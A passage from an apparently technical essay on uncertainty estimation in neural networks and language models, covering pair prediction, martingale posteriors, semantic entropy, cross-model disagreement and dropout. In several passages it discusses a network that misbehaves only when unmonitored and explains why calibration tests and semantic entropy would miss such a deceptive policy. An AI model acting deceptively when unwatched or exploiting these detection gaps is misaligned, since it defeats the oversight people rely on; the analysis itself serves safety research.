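This gives 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 in case A and 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 in case B. After seeing two heads, the three-hypothesis learner has weight 4/5 on "always heads" and 1/5 on "fair", so P(H) is 0.9, P(HH) is 0.85, and the variance is 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04. Anyone can calculate this variance from a predictor's values of P(H) and P(HH), without seeing its hypotheses.

Predictions for two tosses still do not identify the mixture. A learner with its weight spread evenly over all biases from 0 to 1 has an average bias of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. So does a learner that gives equal weight to two coins with biases of about 0.21 and 0.79. The two learners make the same predictions for up to three tosses, but the probability of four heads is 1/5 for the even spread and 7/36 for the two coins. Each additional toss reveals one more moment of the mixture, which is the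 weighted average of the next power of θ.

Predictions for sequences of every length do identify the mixture. In 1929, Bruno de Finetti published a theorem about exchangeable sequences, whose probability doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes. It shows that if a predictor treats an endless sequence of coin tosses as exchangeable, its predictions are exactly those of some mixture of coins with fixed biases. This holds even if nobody built explicit hypotheses into the predictor, so the theorem is the best mathematical support for speaking of an implicit mixture.

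The theorem applies only to repeated draws from one fixed source. An ordinary classifier outputs probabilities for a single label and makes no prediction about a second label for the same input. Researchers have to train it to predict a second label or collect the extra labels.

### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained networks on pairs of independent answers to the same question. The network predicts one answer, then predicts the other after seeing the first. They compare this to a student who peeks at a neighbour's paper, which helps only a student who does not already know the answer. For a question x and an answer y, the network gives y a probability p(y) before the peek and p(y | y) after seeing y as the other answer. Two measures follow:

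- The epistemic variance is p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y)), which is the formula for two tosses in another form.
- The confidence is p(y) ÷ p(y | y).

For "heads" in case A, p(y) is 1/2 and p(y | y) is 1, so the variance is 1/4 and the confidence is 1/2. In case B, the peek changes nothing, so the variance is 0 and the confidence is 1. Johnson and colleagues prove that a network whose pair predictions are calibrated gives the right variance, averaged over the inputs that it does not distinguish. They also prove that the chance of giving an answer that the true source would never give is at most 1 minus the average confidence. In case A, "heads" is impossible half the time, which equals the bound of 1/2.

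The variance estimates were tested on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. The table compares each method's variance estimate with its actual squared error, summed over the possible labels. A harder version of the task added extra labels and scrambled the central pixels.

| Method | Estimated variance | Actual squared error | Estimated variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
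|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, assuming each image has one right label | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, better of two versions | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's variance stayed at 0.014 while its error nearly tripled, because its members made the same error. Pair prediction tracked the error in both versions. Some pair-prediction networks overfit and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty against them. They took the test images from the same collection as the training images.

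In another experiment, they trained a small language model to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a randomly chosen true statement. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, its confidence was 0.53 that the digit was even and 0.28 that its name had five letters, close to the 0.5 and 0.3 expected if all ten digits were equally likely. Its confidence in "That's the number six" was 0.29 rather than 0.1, so either the model favoured six or its pair predictions were slightly off. Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually at or below the bound. A few malformed statements had confidence scores around 10,000, although a calibrated model's confidence cannot exceed 1.

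The third experiment comes closest to the behaviour of the conservative imitator. It used Frozen Lake, a grid game in which an agent can cross a lake to reach its goal, but one random patch of ice is unsafe. The expert demonstrators always saw the patch, while the network saw it only half the time. Each training pair contained two demonstrations with the patch in the same place. If one expert crosses at a certain spot, that spot must be safe, so the other expert is much more likely to cross there too. The confidence for such a route is therefore low when the network cannot see the patch. When only routes with confidence within 0.05 of 1 were accepted, the network crossed the lake when the patch was visible and went around the lake when the patch was hidden.

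### More than two labels for each input

Ahdritz and colleagues generalise from pairs to groups of k independent labels for each input. They aim for what they call higher-order calibration, in which the mixture a predictor outputs for an input matches the real spread of label distributions across all the inputs it treats alike. For the X-rays with a 50% prediction, the right mixture puts all its weight on 50% if every scan is ambiguous, and half on 0% and half on 100% if every scan is clear. In the entropy decomposition, the average entropy of the members then equals the real randomness of the labels, averaged over those inputs, and the disagreement measures how much their label distributions differ.

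One of their procedures needs no retraining. It groups inputs by an existing classifier's predictions, collects k labels for each of many inputs in a group, and uses the observed label frequencies as the mixture. This gives a mixture for an ordinary network, but the information comes from the new labels. The mixture describes the inputs that the network confuses, so any other network that confused the same inputs would get the same mixture.

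The theorem can require many labelled inputs. For 95% confidence and an error of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2, it requires about 1,000 per group with two possible labels and k = 2. With ten possible labels, it requires about 8,000 per group at k = 2 and 12.8 million at k = 10. Small values of k are enough for some purposes. For example, pairs suffice if researchers measure randomness by 4p(1 − p) instead of entropy.

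In their CIFAR-10H test, Ahdritz and colleagues divided 5,000 images among 100 groups, about 50 per group, so the theorem did not guarantee the result. The estimates of label randomness still became more accurate as k grew, with a clear gain over pairs. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in close-up, which people still recognised easily. Those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurry or ambiguous, and people disagreed about them.

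Both this method and pair prediction need several independent answers to the same question. These can come from a group of experts or from a large model that a smaller one is learning to copy. But an outcome that happens only once, such as whether a particular patient recovers, provides only one answer.

### Imagining the rest of the data

A predictor can also generate the missing observations itself. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, start from the idea that uncertainty about a parameter comes from missing data, since anyone who saw every toss of a coin would know its bias. Their method, predictive resampling, works as follows:

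1. Draw the next observation from the predictive distribution.
2. Add it to the data as if it were real, and update the predictive distribution.
3. Continue until the quantity of interest, such as the frequency of heads, settles down, and record its value.
4. Return to the real data and repeat the whole process many times.

The recorded values form the martingale posterior. For the learner that has seen two heads, every toss is a head in four-fifths of the imagined futures, and the frequency of heads settles at 1. In the remaining fifth, a tail turns up, which rules out "always heads", and the frequency settles at 1/2. The procedure therefore recovers both hypotheses and their posterior weights from the predictive rule alone. Fong, Holmes and Walker use a theorem of Joseph Doob to show that predictive resampling is the same as sampling from the posterior whenever the predictive rule comes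 from a Bayesian mixture.

The rule satisfies the martingale condition if imagined data does not change the prediction on average. Otherwise, the learner would gain information from its own guesses. After an imagined head, the learner's probability of heads rises from 0.9 to 17/18, and after an imagined tail it falls to 1/2. The average, 0.9 × 17/18 + 0.1 × 1/2, is still 0.9.

Statisticians have since applied the method to rules that do not come from an explicit mixture. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) applies it to data about directions and lists 2025 extensions to time series, quantile regression and finite mixtures, and a 2026 parametric version. *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) uses it to cluster data. These methods do not require a prior over parameters, but the choice of predictive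 rule takes the prior's role, so a different rule gives a different posterior.

### Networks trained to output a Bayesian average

A neural network can learn such a predictive rule. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller et al., 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers, like most language models. The designers choose a prior. For each data set, they draw a hypothesis from the prior, generate a small data set from it, and train the network to predict a held-out outcome from the rest. The network that minimises the logarithmic loss over many such data sets gives the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by posterior probability. The trained network approximates the predictions of Bayesian neural networks orders of magnitude faster than standard methods that sample or fit a posterior for each data set.

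A loss on single outcomes is enough here because the target is only the average of the members' predictions. The network outputs only this average, but its successive predictions contain information about the members. If the training data came from the two coins of case A, a well-trained network would give heads a probability of 1/2 before any toss and 1 after seeing a head. Predictive resampling could then recover the two coins.

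In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), a ten-layer transformer trained on synthetic tasks came close to the ideal Bayesian predictor, but the approximation became harder as the number of mixture components and dimensions grew. The safety theorems allow lists with vastly more hypotheses than such tests have covered.

In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that takes a data set and outputs samples from the posterior, rather than only an average over it. It does this using a method that turns random noise into draws from a complicated distribution. For statistical models such as generalized linear models, its samples on real data sets were similar in quality to those from standard methods. Each sample is a complete set of parameters that can be run on any new input, so this work comes closer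 to an explicit set of hypotheses than any other method here. However, these hypotheses are about the data set in the prompt, and they come from a family that the designers specified in advance.

### Is learning from a prompt Bayesian?

Language models do not receive this deliberate training, but they also learn from examples in their prompts, a process called in-context learning. Xie and colleagues argued in 2021 that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. On their account, the examples are evidence about a hidden variable behind the text, such as a topic, and the model's prediction averages over that variable's possible values. If so, the model's outputs would be those of a mixture.

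Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with the martingale condition. They describe a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the other 50. The order of the patients carries no information, so the model's prediction for patient 51 should equal its average prediction for patient 100 after it has generated results for patients 51 to 99.

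In one study, six models received examples from a known source, and each generated many continuations. The sources were biased coins, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short texts about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. The study then checked whether the average drifted as a continuation grew longer, and whether the correlation between outcomes depended on how far apart they were. For comparison, it ran the same checks on an explicit Bayesian model.

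With 50 coin flips in the prompt and 25 imagined ones, most models stayed within the Bayesian range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.5. The models deviated more often with 100 imagined flips. On the bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main test, and GPT-3.5 did so in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the medical texts. Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coins than the older GPT-3.

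A further test measured how quickly the spread of the approximate martingale posterior shrank as the prompt grew. The spread shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few examples. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate but did not match it.

The tests by Falck and colleagues show that language models do not treat the examples in a prompt as exchangeable draws, the condition that de Finetti's theorem requires. This is narrower than their conclusion that in-context learning is not Bayesian. A language model that predicts one token at a time assigns a definite probability to every sequence, so its updates on a prompt always obey the rules of conditional probability. A mixture could fail the same tests if some of its members were sources that change over time, such as a list of coin flips followed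 by commentary. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and kept the continuations short because of it. If a model had a 1% chance of leaving the task at each step, it would have left in 22% of continuations after 25 steps and in 63% after 100.

Even on this reading, the result is a problem for extracting hypotheses from a language model by sampling imagined data, because part of the spread would come from drift rather than uncertainty about the source. The later success of Reuter and colleagues does not conflict with this result, since they trained their transformer on data from specified statistical models. All six models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results do not show how current models would behave. The tests also examine only outputs, so they cannot show whether competing strategies inside a network produce them.

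### Hidden facts and rival policies

These methods recover uncertainty about something hidden in the source of the data, such as a coin's bias, a digit of π or the place where the ice is unsafe. The safety theorems require hypotheses about how the trusted person acts. The methods can recover such hypotheses when the hidden thing is a fact about that person that affects many observations. In the travel-agency problem, for example, the demonstrator answers each question with a fixed but unknown probability. An ideal predictor's imagined answers would show which probabilities still had weight in its predictions.

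Pair predictions could then support a cautious rule without access to the members. If a hypothesis has weight w, its probability for an answer differs from the average by at most √(variance × (1 − w) ÷ w). For the learner that has seen two heads, the variance is 0.04 and the average is 0.9. A hypothesis with weight 1/5 must therefore give heads a probability of at least 0.9 − √(0.04 × 4) = 0.5, which is the fair coin's probability. If designers knew that the trustworthy hypothesis had at least a certain weight, they could use this lower bound in place of the conservative imitator's minimum. When that weight is small, the bound is very sensitive to errors in the variance. With w at one in a million, an error of one millionth in the variance can move the bound by the full range from 0 to 1.

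Recovering complete hypotheses is harder, because a hypothesis is a rule for every input, while training on pairs or groups of labels gives a separate mixture for each input or group of inputs. Suppose a network's mixture is half "cast" and half "no cast" for each of two X-rays. We cannot tell from these mixtures whether the hypothesis that predicts a cast for the first X-ray also predicts one for the second. Joint predictions about different inputs could answer this, but repeated labels for the same input cannot.

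Good pair predictions do not, however, show which policy the network itself is following. A network that misbehaves only when nobody is monitoring it can describe coins and X-rays as accurately as an honest network and make equally good pair predictions. Both networks would pass a calibration test on inputs like those in training, where they behave the same way. Ahdritz and colleagues leave the detection of inputs unlike the training data to future research.

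Sampling imagined futures would help recover both policies if the network computed a Bayesian average over them. With a weight of 0.99 on the honest policy and 0.01 on the deceptive one, about 1 in 100 imagined futures that included the unmonitored circumstances would show the deceptive behaviour. If the network implements only the deceptive policy, sampling cannot recover the honest one.

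## Does semantic entropy measure disagreement between hypotheses?

Researchers often test whether a language model is guessing by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers, which is called a self-consistency check. Semantic entropy is a self-consistency check that measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Every answer comes from the same model's predictive distribution, so the variation is first of all output variance. Two answers to the same question, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney", can contradict each other, but that alone doesn't show that they come from different hypotheses.

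### Counting meanings instead of wordings

A language model can word one answer in many ways, and differences in wording say nothing about doubt. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a method that ignores them, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further in the journal *Nature*. It has three steps:

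1. Sample several answers to the question from one model, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. Another language model judges this with the question in view, because "Paris" asserts nothing alone but is a complete claim in reply to "What is the capital of France?"
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

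If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of samples in each group takes their place. Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1:

| Meaning | Samples | Share p | −p × log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.295 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. It would be 0 bits if all ten answers had the same meaning and 3.32 bits if each had a different meaning.

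The grouping can change the score a great deal. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives a score of 1.36 bits. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two answers count as one and the score falls to 0.47 bits. Kuhn and colleagues checked the automatic judgements of equivalence against 300 hand-labelled answers and found them right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

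Longer answers are harder to group because they make several claims at once. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports that for Llama-3.1-8B, the number of groups rises with average answer length (rank correlation 0.83). When every sample is in its own group, the version of semantic entropy that counts samples gives every such question the same score.

### Detecting made-up answers

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, depending only on the random seed.

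They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on 400 questions from each of five collections covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school mathematics. They withheld the reference passages that came with some questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each question they sampled ten answers to compute the semantic entropy and one more at a low temperature, which favours the most probable words. They then measured how well the semantic entropy predicted whether the low-temperature answer was wrong.

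Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the results were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
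| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" also applied the method to biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. It split the text into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed the entropy of new answers to those questions. Semantic entropy again beat asking the model directly, except when the system could reject more than a fifth of the claims, starting with the most doubtful.

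*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that sampling multiplies the computation needed for each answer by 5 to 10. The paper instead uses a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether semantic entropy will be high or low. The researchers train it on questions for which they have already sampled ten answers, so nobody has to label any answer as right or wrong. The probe works less well than full sampling, but on new kinds of question it works better than probes trained directly on correctness. It can also run on the last word of the question, before the model has written anything. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) keeps the sampling but reports that a Bayesian estimate of the entropy needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

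How well such methods work on newer models depends heavily on the test. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, report an AUROC of 0.88 on trivia questions for a variant that adjusts the score using features of each group. They highlight its advantage over the entropy of individual tokens (0.65), which is little evidence of how much it improves on plain semantic entropy. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested a close relative of semantic entropy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is barely better than chance. The models and questions differ from those in the *Nature* study, so this does not establish that the method gets worse as models improve.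 The newest models in any of these tests date from 2025.

### One predictive distribution

Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* that the frequencies of repeated answers to one prompt converge to the probabilities the model already assigns, so sampling more answers does not reveal what produced them. An ordinary network is the only member of its mixture, so its semantic entropy contains none of the disagreement term in the BALD decomposition.

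Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, reach the same result from a slightly different decomposition. They ask how far one given model might be from the true one, when the training data leave several other models plausible:

total uncertainty = entropy of the given model's prediction + average divergence of that model from the plausible alternatives

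If the outcomes are meanings, the first term is semantic entropy, which they classify as aleatoric. The second term is epistemic, and computing it requires the alternatives. Suppose a model always answers "Sydney", while every plausible alternative gives "Sydney" a probability of 1/4. The semantic entropy is 0, but the second term, the divergence, is 2 bits.

If the network's probabilities are an average over hidden hypotheses, semantic entropy is only an upper limit on how much those hypotheses disagree, as entropy is for any output distribution.

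The groups of answers cannot serve as those hypotheses. The "Canberra" group exists only for one question about Australia, so we cannot use it to answer a question about Brazil. Its share of 0.6 is the weight of an answer, not of a hypothesis.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) proposed iterative prompting to estimate the epistemic part of a single model's uncertainty. As Hamidieh and colleagues describe it, the method queries the model repeatedly, adds its previous answers to the prompt and measures inconsistencies in the resulting probabilities. This resembles pair prediction, with the model's own earlier answers in place of a second independent answer.

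The reported gains over self-consistency were mainly on questions with several right answers, with little benefit on questions with only one. This makes sense, because a question with one right answer has no legitimate variety to separate from ignorance. The method also relies on the model treating the added answers as an ideal learner would. Tests by Falck and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since the predictions of several language models drifted as the models extended a sequence with their own samples.

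### Questions with several right answers

A model that has learned many right answers to a question can have a higher semantic entropy than one that has learned none. A model that names eight desert animals with equal probability has a semantic entropy of 3 bits, more than twice that of the model that was unsure about Canberra.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, another accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third lacks a detail needed to answer it. Human annotators checked the questions. The test covered 16 uncertainty measures and five models, including GPT-4.1.

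The performance measure was the prediction–rejection ratio, which shows how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improves as the system rejects the most uncertain ones. It is 1 if the system always rejects wrong answers first and 0 if it rejects at random. For ambiguous questions, only a request for clarification counted as right. The averages over the five models were:

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
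|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density, which also combines probabilities with meaning | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Probability of the answer's wording | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Confidence that the model states in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Every measure got worse when questions had several right answers. Semantic entropy's score fell by about a quarter, which was among the smaller drops. Stated confidence fell the most on average, although GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored 0.855 on single-answer questions, about twice the score of the two smallest models. Goloburda and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering.

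Ambiguous questions caused the opposite error. The models almost never asked for clarification and usually picked one reading of the question and answered it consistently, so uncertainty scores were lower than for questions the models got wrong. Goloburda and colleagues also cite a study by Tomov and colleagues in which the performance of uncertainty measures dropped close to chance on ambiguous questions.

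*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that uncertainty scores predict errors better when combined with a separate signal of whether the question is ambiguous. This suggests that the scores don't measure only a model's ignorance. The method needs training questions labelled as ambiguous or not, and the study covers only English text.

Some answers are neither equivalent nor contradictory. "In the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but not the reverse, so semantic entropy puts them in different groups. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) criticises this for counting the same probability twice. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case, in which some answers gave the exact date a television service launched and others gave only the year. Semantic entropy flagged a confabulation although the answers were compatible.

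For some questions, a wide spread of answers reflects disagreement among the people who wrote the training text, and additional knowledge would not remove it. Moore and colleagues compared human disagreement with language models' uncertainty on 38 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with at least 5,079 human responses. One form of entropy, computed over the ten most probable next tokens, tended to track human disagreement, although the match depended on model size.

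### One wrong answer, repeated

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is 0. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which a model's five answers to a question were all wrong and all meant the same thing. It also reports that in some data sets, nearly half of the cases in which all the samples agree are wrong. A system that asked for help only when its samples disagreed would act on these wrong answers.

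A small number of samples can also agree by chance. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.9, ten samples will all give that answer 35% of the time. With probability 0.99, they will do so 90% of the time, and it would take about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing any alternative. The conservative imitator avoids this problem because it reads the prediction of each member of its top set directly.

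Aichberger and colleagues reduce this sampling problem by searching for alternative answers. Their method finds the words that contribute most to an answer's meaning, replaces one with a probable word that would change that meaning, and has the model generate the rest. In a sentence about who proposed the theory of relativity, it would replace "Einstein" rather than "proposed". The method then corrects the probabilities to account for the replacement. It estimates semantic entropy more accurately than random sampling, but an alternative that has almost no probability under the model still adds almost nothing to the score.

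Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that their method covers consistent errors, such as those made by models that learned a common misconception, reason badly in a systematic way or systematically mislead the user. A deceptive policy that always gives the same false answer would have a semantic entropy of 0.

### Comparing answers from different models

Hamidieh and colleagues look for consistent errors by comparing a model's answers with those of other models. They score each pair of answers by similarity of meaning, where 1 means identical, and compute:

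- self-inconsistency = 1 − the average similarity between answers from the same model
- total uncertainty = 1 − the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the group
- cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − self-inconsistency

If one model always answers "Sydney" and another always answers "Canberra", and we score the similarity of these answers as 0, then each model's self-inconsistency is 0 and the cross-model disagreement is 1.

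This difference resembles the BALD disagreement term, but it can be negative, which BALD cannot be because it is a mutual information. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" nine times in ten and "Sydney" once, and the comparison model always answers "Canberra". The self-inconsistency is 0.18 and the total uncertainty is 0.10, so the difference is −0.08.

The main experiment used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers, on ten tasks that ranged from trivia to translation and summaries. It compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of the five, so the total number of samples was equal. Adding cross-model disagreement improved the average AUROC on every task. The gains were largest on questions that require facts from several documents (0.15), questions in a conversation about a passage (0.14) and translation from German (0.13), and small on mathematics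 and on questions that test common misconceptions. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still only a little better than chance.

The effect on accuracy was smaller. When the system declined to answer the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty, its accuracy on the rest rose from 66.2% to 69.2% for questions that require several documents, but fell from 75.0% to 73.0% for questions about misconceptions.

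Cross-model disagreement was most useful where self-consistency fails. Among the 5% most self-consistent answers, wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model disagreement than right ones. Xue and colleagues had earlier proposed consulting a second model only when the first model's self-inconsistency is moderate, but that rule would skip these confident errors.

Models may also disagree when a question has several right answers, because each may choose a different one. Across the tasks, disagreement predicted errors best where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72). It predicted them poorly on summaries, which have many acceptable versions.

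The models in the comparison group can each run separately on the same input. Hamidieh and colleagues weight them equally because they perform similarly. But none is known to be trustworthy, and models that share training data or design can make the same mistake. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found shared errors in ensembles too. The extra information also comes from other trained networks, so the gains are not evidence that any single network contains several hypotheses.

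*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) estimates the disagreement term itself with a group of small "draft" models. Some systems already run such models to propose words that a larger model then checks, so the method adds little computation. On mathematics problems, its estimates had up to 37% less error than those of other methods. The paper measures this error against a reference value from copies of the large model with random noise added to their parameters. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that such copies can be nearly identical, in which case their disagreement stays small even when the original model is wrong.

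### Spread as a sign of ignorance

A good explanation for semantic entropy's success in the *Nature* study is that it measures only epistemic uncertainty when a question has exactly one right answer. The true distribution over meanings then has no spread, so any spread in a calibrated model's predictions must come from lack of knowledge. In mixture terms, each possible fact is a hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to its own answer, and semantic entropy measures the disagreement between these hypotheses. Kossen and colleagues' probes give this reading some support, because they show that a model's internal state contains information about the spread before the model answers.

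The explanation depends on calibration and on knowing that only one answer is right. *Semantic Energy* makes a similar point about calibration, arguing that entropy represents uncertainty accurately only if the training data match the real world and the model has fitted them without bias. A model that repeats a misconception violates this condition. When a trusted person could reasonably act in several ways, as with most open-ended requests, a rule based on semantic entropy would send many unnecessary queries.

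A score can also have a high AUROC and still be unable to detect some errors. Suppose semantic entropy is 0 for every right answer and for 42% of wrong answers, and positive for the other wrong answers. Its AUROC is then 0.79, the same as in the *Nature* study, but no threshold can separate that 42% from the right answers. By contrast, Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues bounds the probability that the true policy ever leaves the top set, however the mistakes are distributed.

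Karimi and colleagues combine their variant of semantic entropy with conformal methods, which provide a guarantee for an ordinary model. These methods use labelled examples to set a threshold so that a chosen error rate holds on average for new inputs from the same source. The designers need no list of hypotheses, but they need examples of the situations that matter, including any in which nobody is monitoring the model.

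## Are dropout subnetworks separate hypotheses?

Semantic entropy draws many answers from one fixed network, whereas dropout changes the network on each run by randomly switching off some of its units, the small elements whose outputs feed later layers. The remaining units form a subnetwork that gives its own prediction for every input. Each subnetwork meets the definition of a hypothesis, so one trained network seems to contain an enormous number of them.

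### Many networks with one set of parameters

Designers introduced dropout to stop networks from fitting accidents of their training data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. At each training step, remove each unit with a fixed probability, the drop rate, by setting its output to zero.
2. Adjust the parameters of the subnetwork that remains so that its error falls, and leave the removed units' parameters alone.
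3. Restore all the units and repeat with a new random selection.

Applying dropout to 500 units gives 2⁵⁰⁰ possible subnetworks, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) credits Hinton and colleagues (2012) with the idea that dropout is a way to average the predictions of this many networks with little computation.

*Maxout Networks* (2013) compares dropout with bagging, which trains separate models on different subsets of the data and averages their predictions. Dropout instead trains each sampled subnetwork for a single step, and all the subnetworks share parameters. Almost all of the 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ subnetworks are never sampled, so their predictions depend on how training the others changed the shared parameters. According to the paper, dropout resembles training an ensemble only if each update is large enough to make the current subnetwork fit the current input well.

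After training, the usual practice is to keep every unit and scale down its output to match how often it was present during training. For a drop rate of one half, this means halving the weights. One run then gives the geometric mean of the subnetworks' predictions, or an approximation to it in networks with several layers. A mixture uses the ordinary weighted average, which can differ. If two equally weighted subnetworks give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the mixture predicts 0.7, while the geometric mean, rescaled so that heads and tails sum to one, predicts 0.75. An ordinary run also combines the subnetworks' predictions into one, so it doesn't show how much they disagree.

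Dropout's success at improving accuracy doesn't establish that the subnetworks are distinct. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) compared dropout with ensembles of the same kinds of subnetworks, each with its own parameters. Sharing parameters itself helped significantly to limit overfitting. The comparison ensembles had at most several hundred members, so the study left open how much of the benefit comes from the vast implied ensemble. Hinton and colleagues also offered another explanation, that random removal forces each unit to be useful alongside many different combinations of others.

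### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on after training. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same input through the network many times, dropping a different random set of units each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance is the estimate of uncertainty. For a classifier, the BALD decomposition can be computed from the same runs by treating each run's output as one member's prediction.

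Gal and Ghahramani justified dropout as variational inference, which replaces an intractable posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family. As Gillis and Trappenberg describe it, each distribution in the dropout family combines one trained set of parameters with random switches that turn units on or off. Training adjusts the parameters, and the drop rate sets how often each unit is off. If the trained distribution were close to the true posterior, the subnetworks would be a sample of plausible hypotheses.

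The closest distribution in a family can still be far from the posterior. Closeness is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the approximation from the posterior, which is infinite if the approximation gives weight to something the posterior excludes but can be small if the approximation leaves out a hypothesis. In case A, the posterior is split equally between "always heads" and "always tails", and an approximation that keeps only "always heads" has a divergence of 1 bit. If the two weights were 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence from leaving out the second hypothesis would be 0.014 bits. A conservative imitator might need that second hypothesis, because the trustworthy policy is not guaranteed to have most of the weight.

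### How much the subnetworks vary in the simplest case

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the output of Monte Carlo dropout for a network simple enough to solve exactly. They extended Osband's 2016 analysis and corrected its calculation of the best weights.

The network has K units and no input, and it learns to output one number. Each unit contributes its weight if dropout keeps it, which happens with probability p, and nothing otherwise. Training with dropout should push all the weights to the same value w, so the output f is w times the number of units kept. That number has mean Kp and variance Kp(1 − p), which gives:

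E[f] = wKp

Var[f] = w²Kp(1 − p)

Training minimises the expected squared distance between f and ȳ, the average of the observed values:

E[(f − ȳ)²] = w²Kp(1 − p) + (wKp − ȳ)²

The first term is the variance of f, and the second is the squared error of its mean. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = ȳ ÷ (Kp − p + 1). Putting this weight into the expression for the variance gives:

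Var[f] = Kp(1 − p)ȳ² ÷ (Kp − p + 1)²

This formula includes neither the number of observations nor their spread, although a Bayesian learner's uncertainty about an average depends on both. If the observations have standard deviation σ and the learner starts with little idea of the average, the posterior variance after n observations is about σ²/n.

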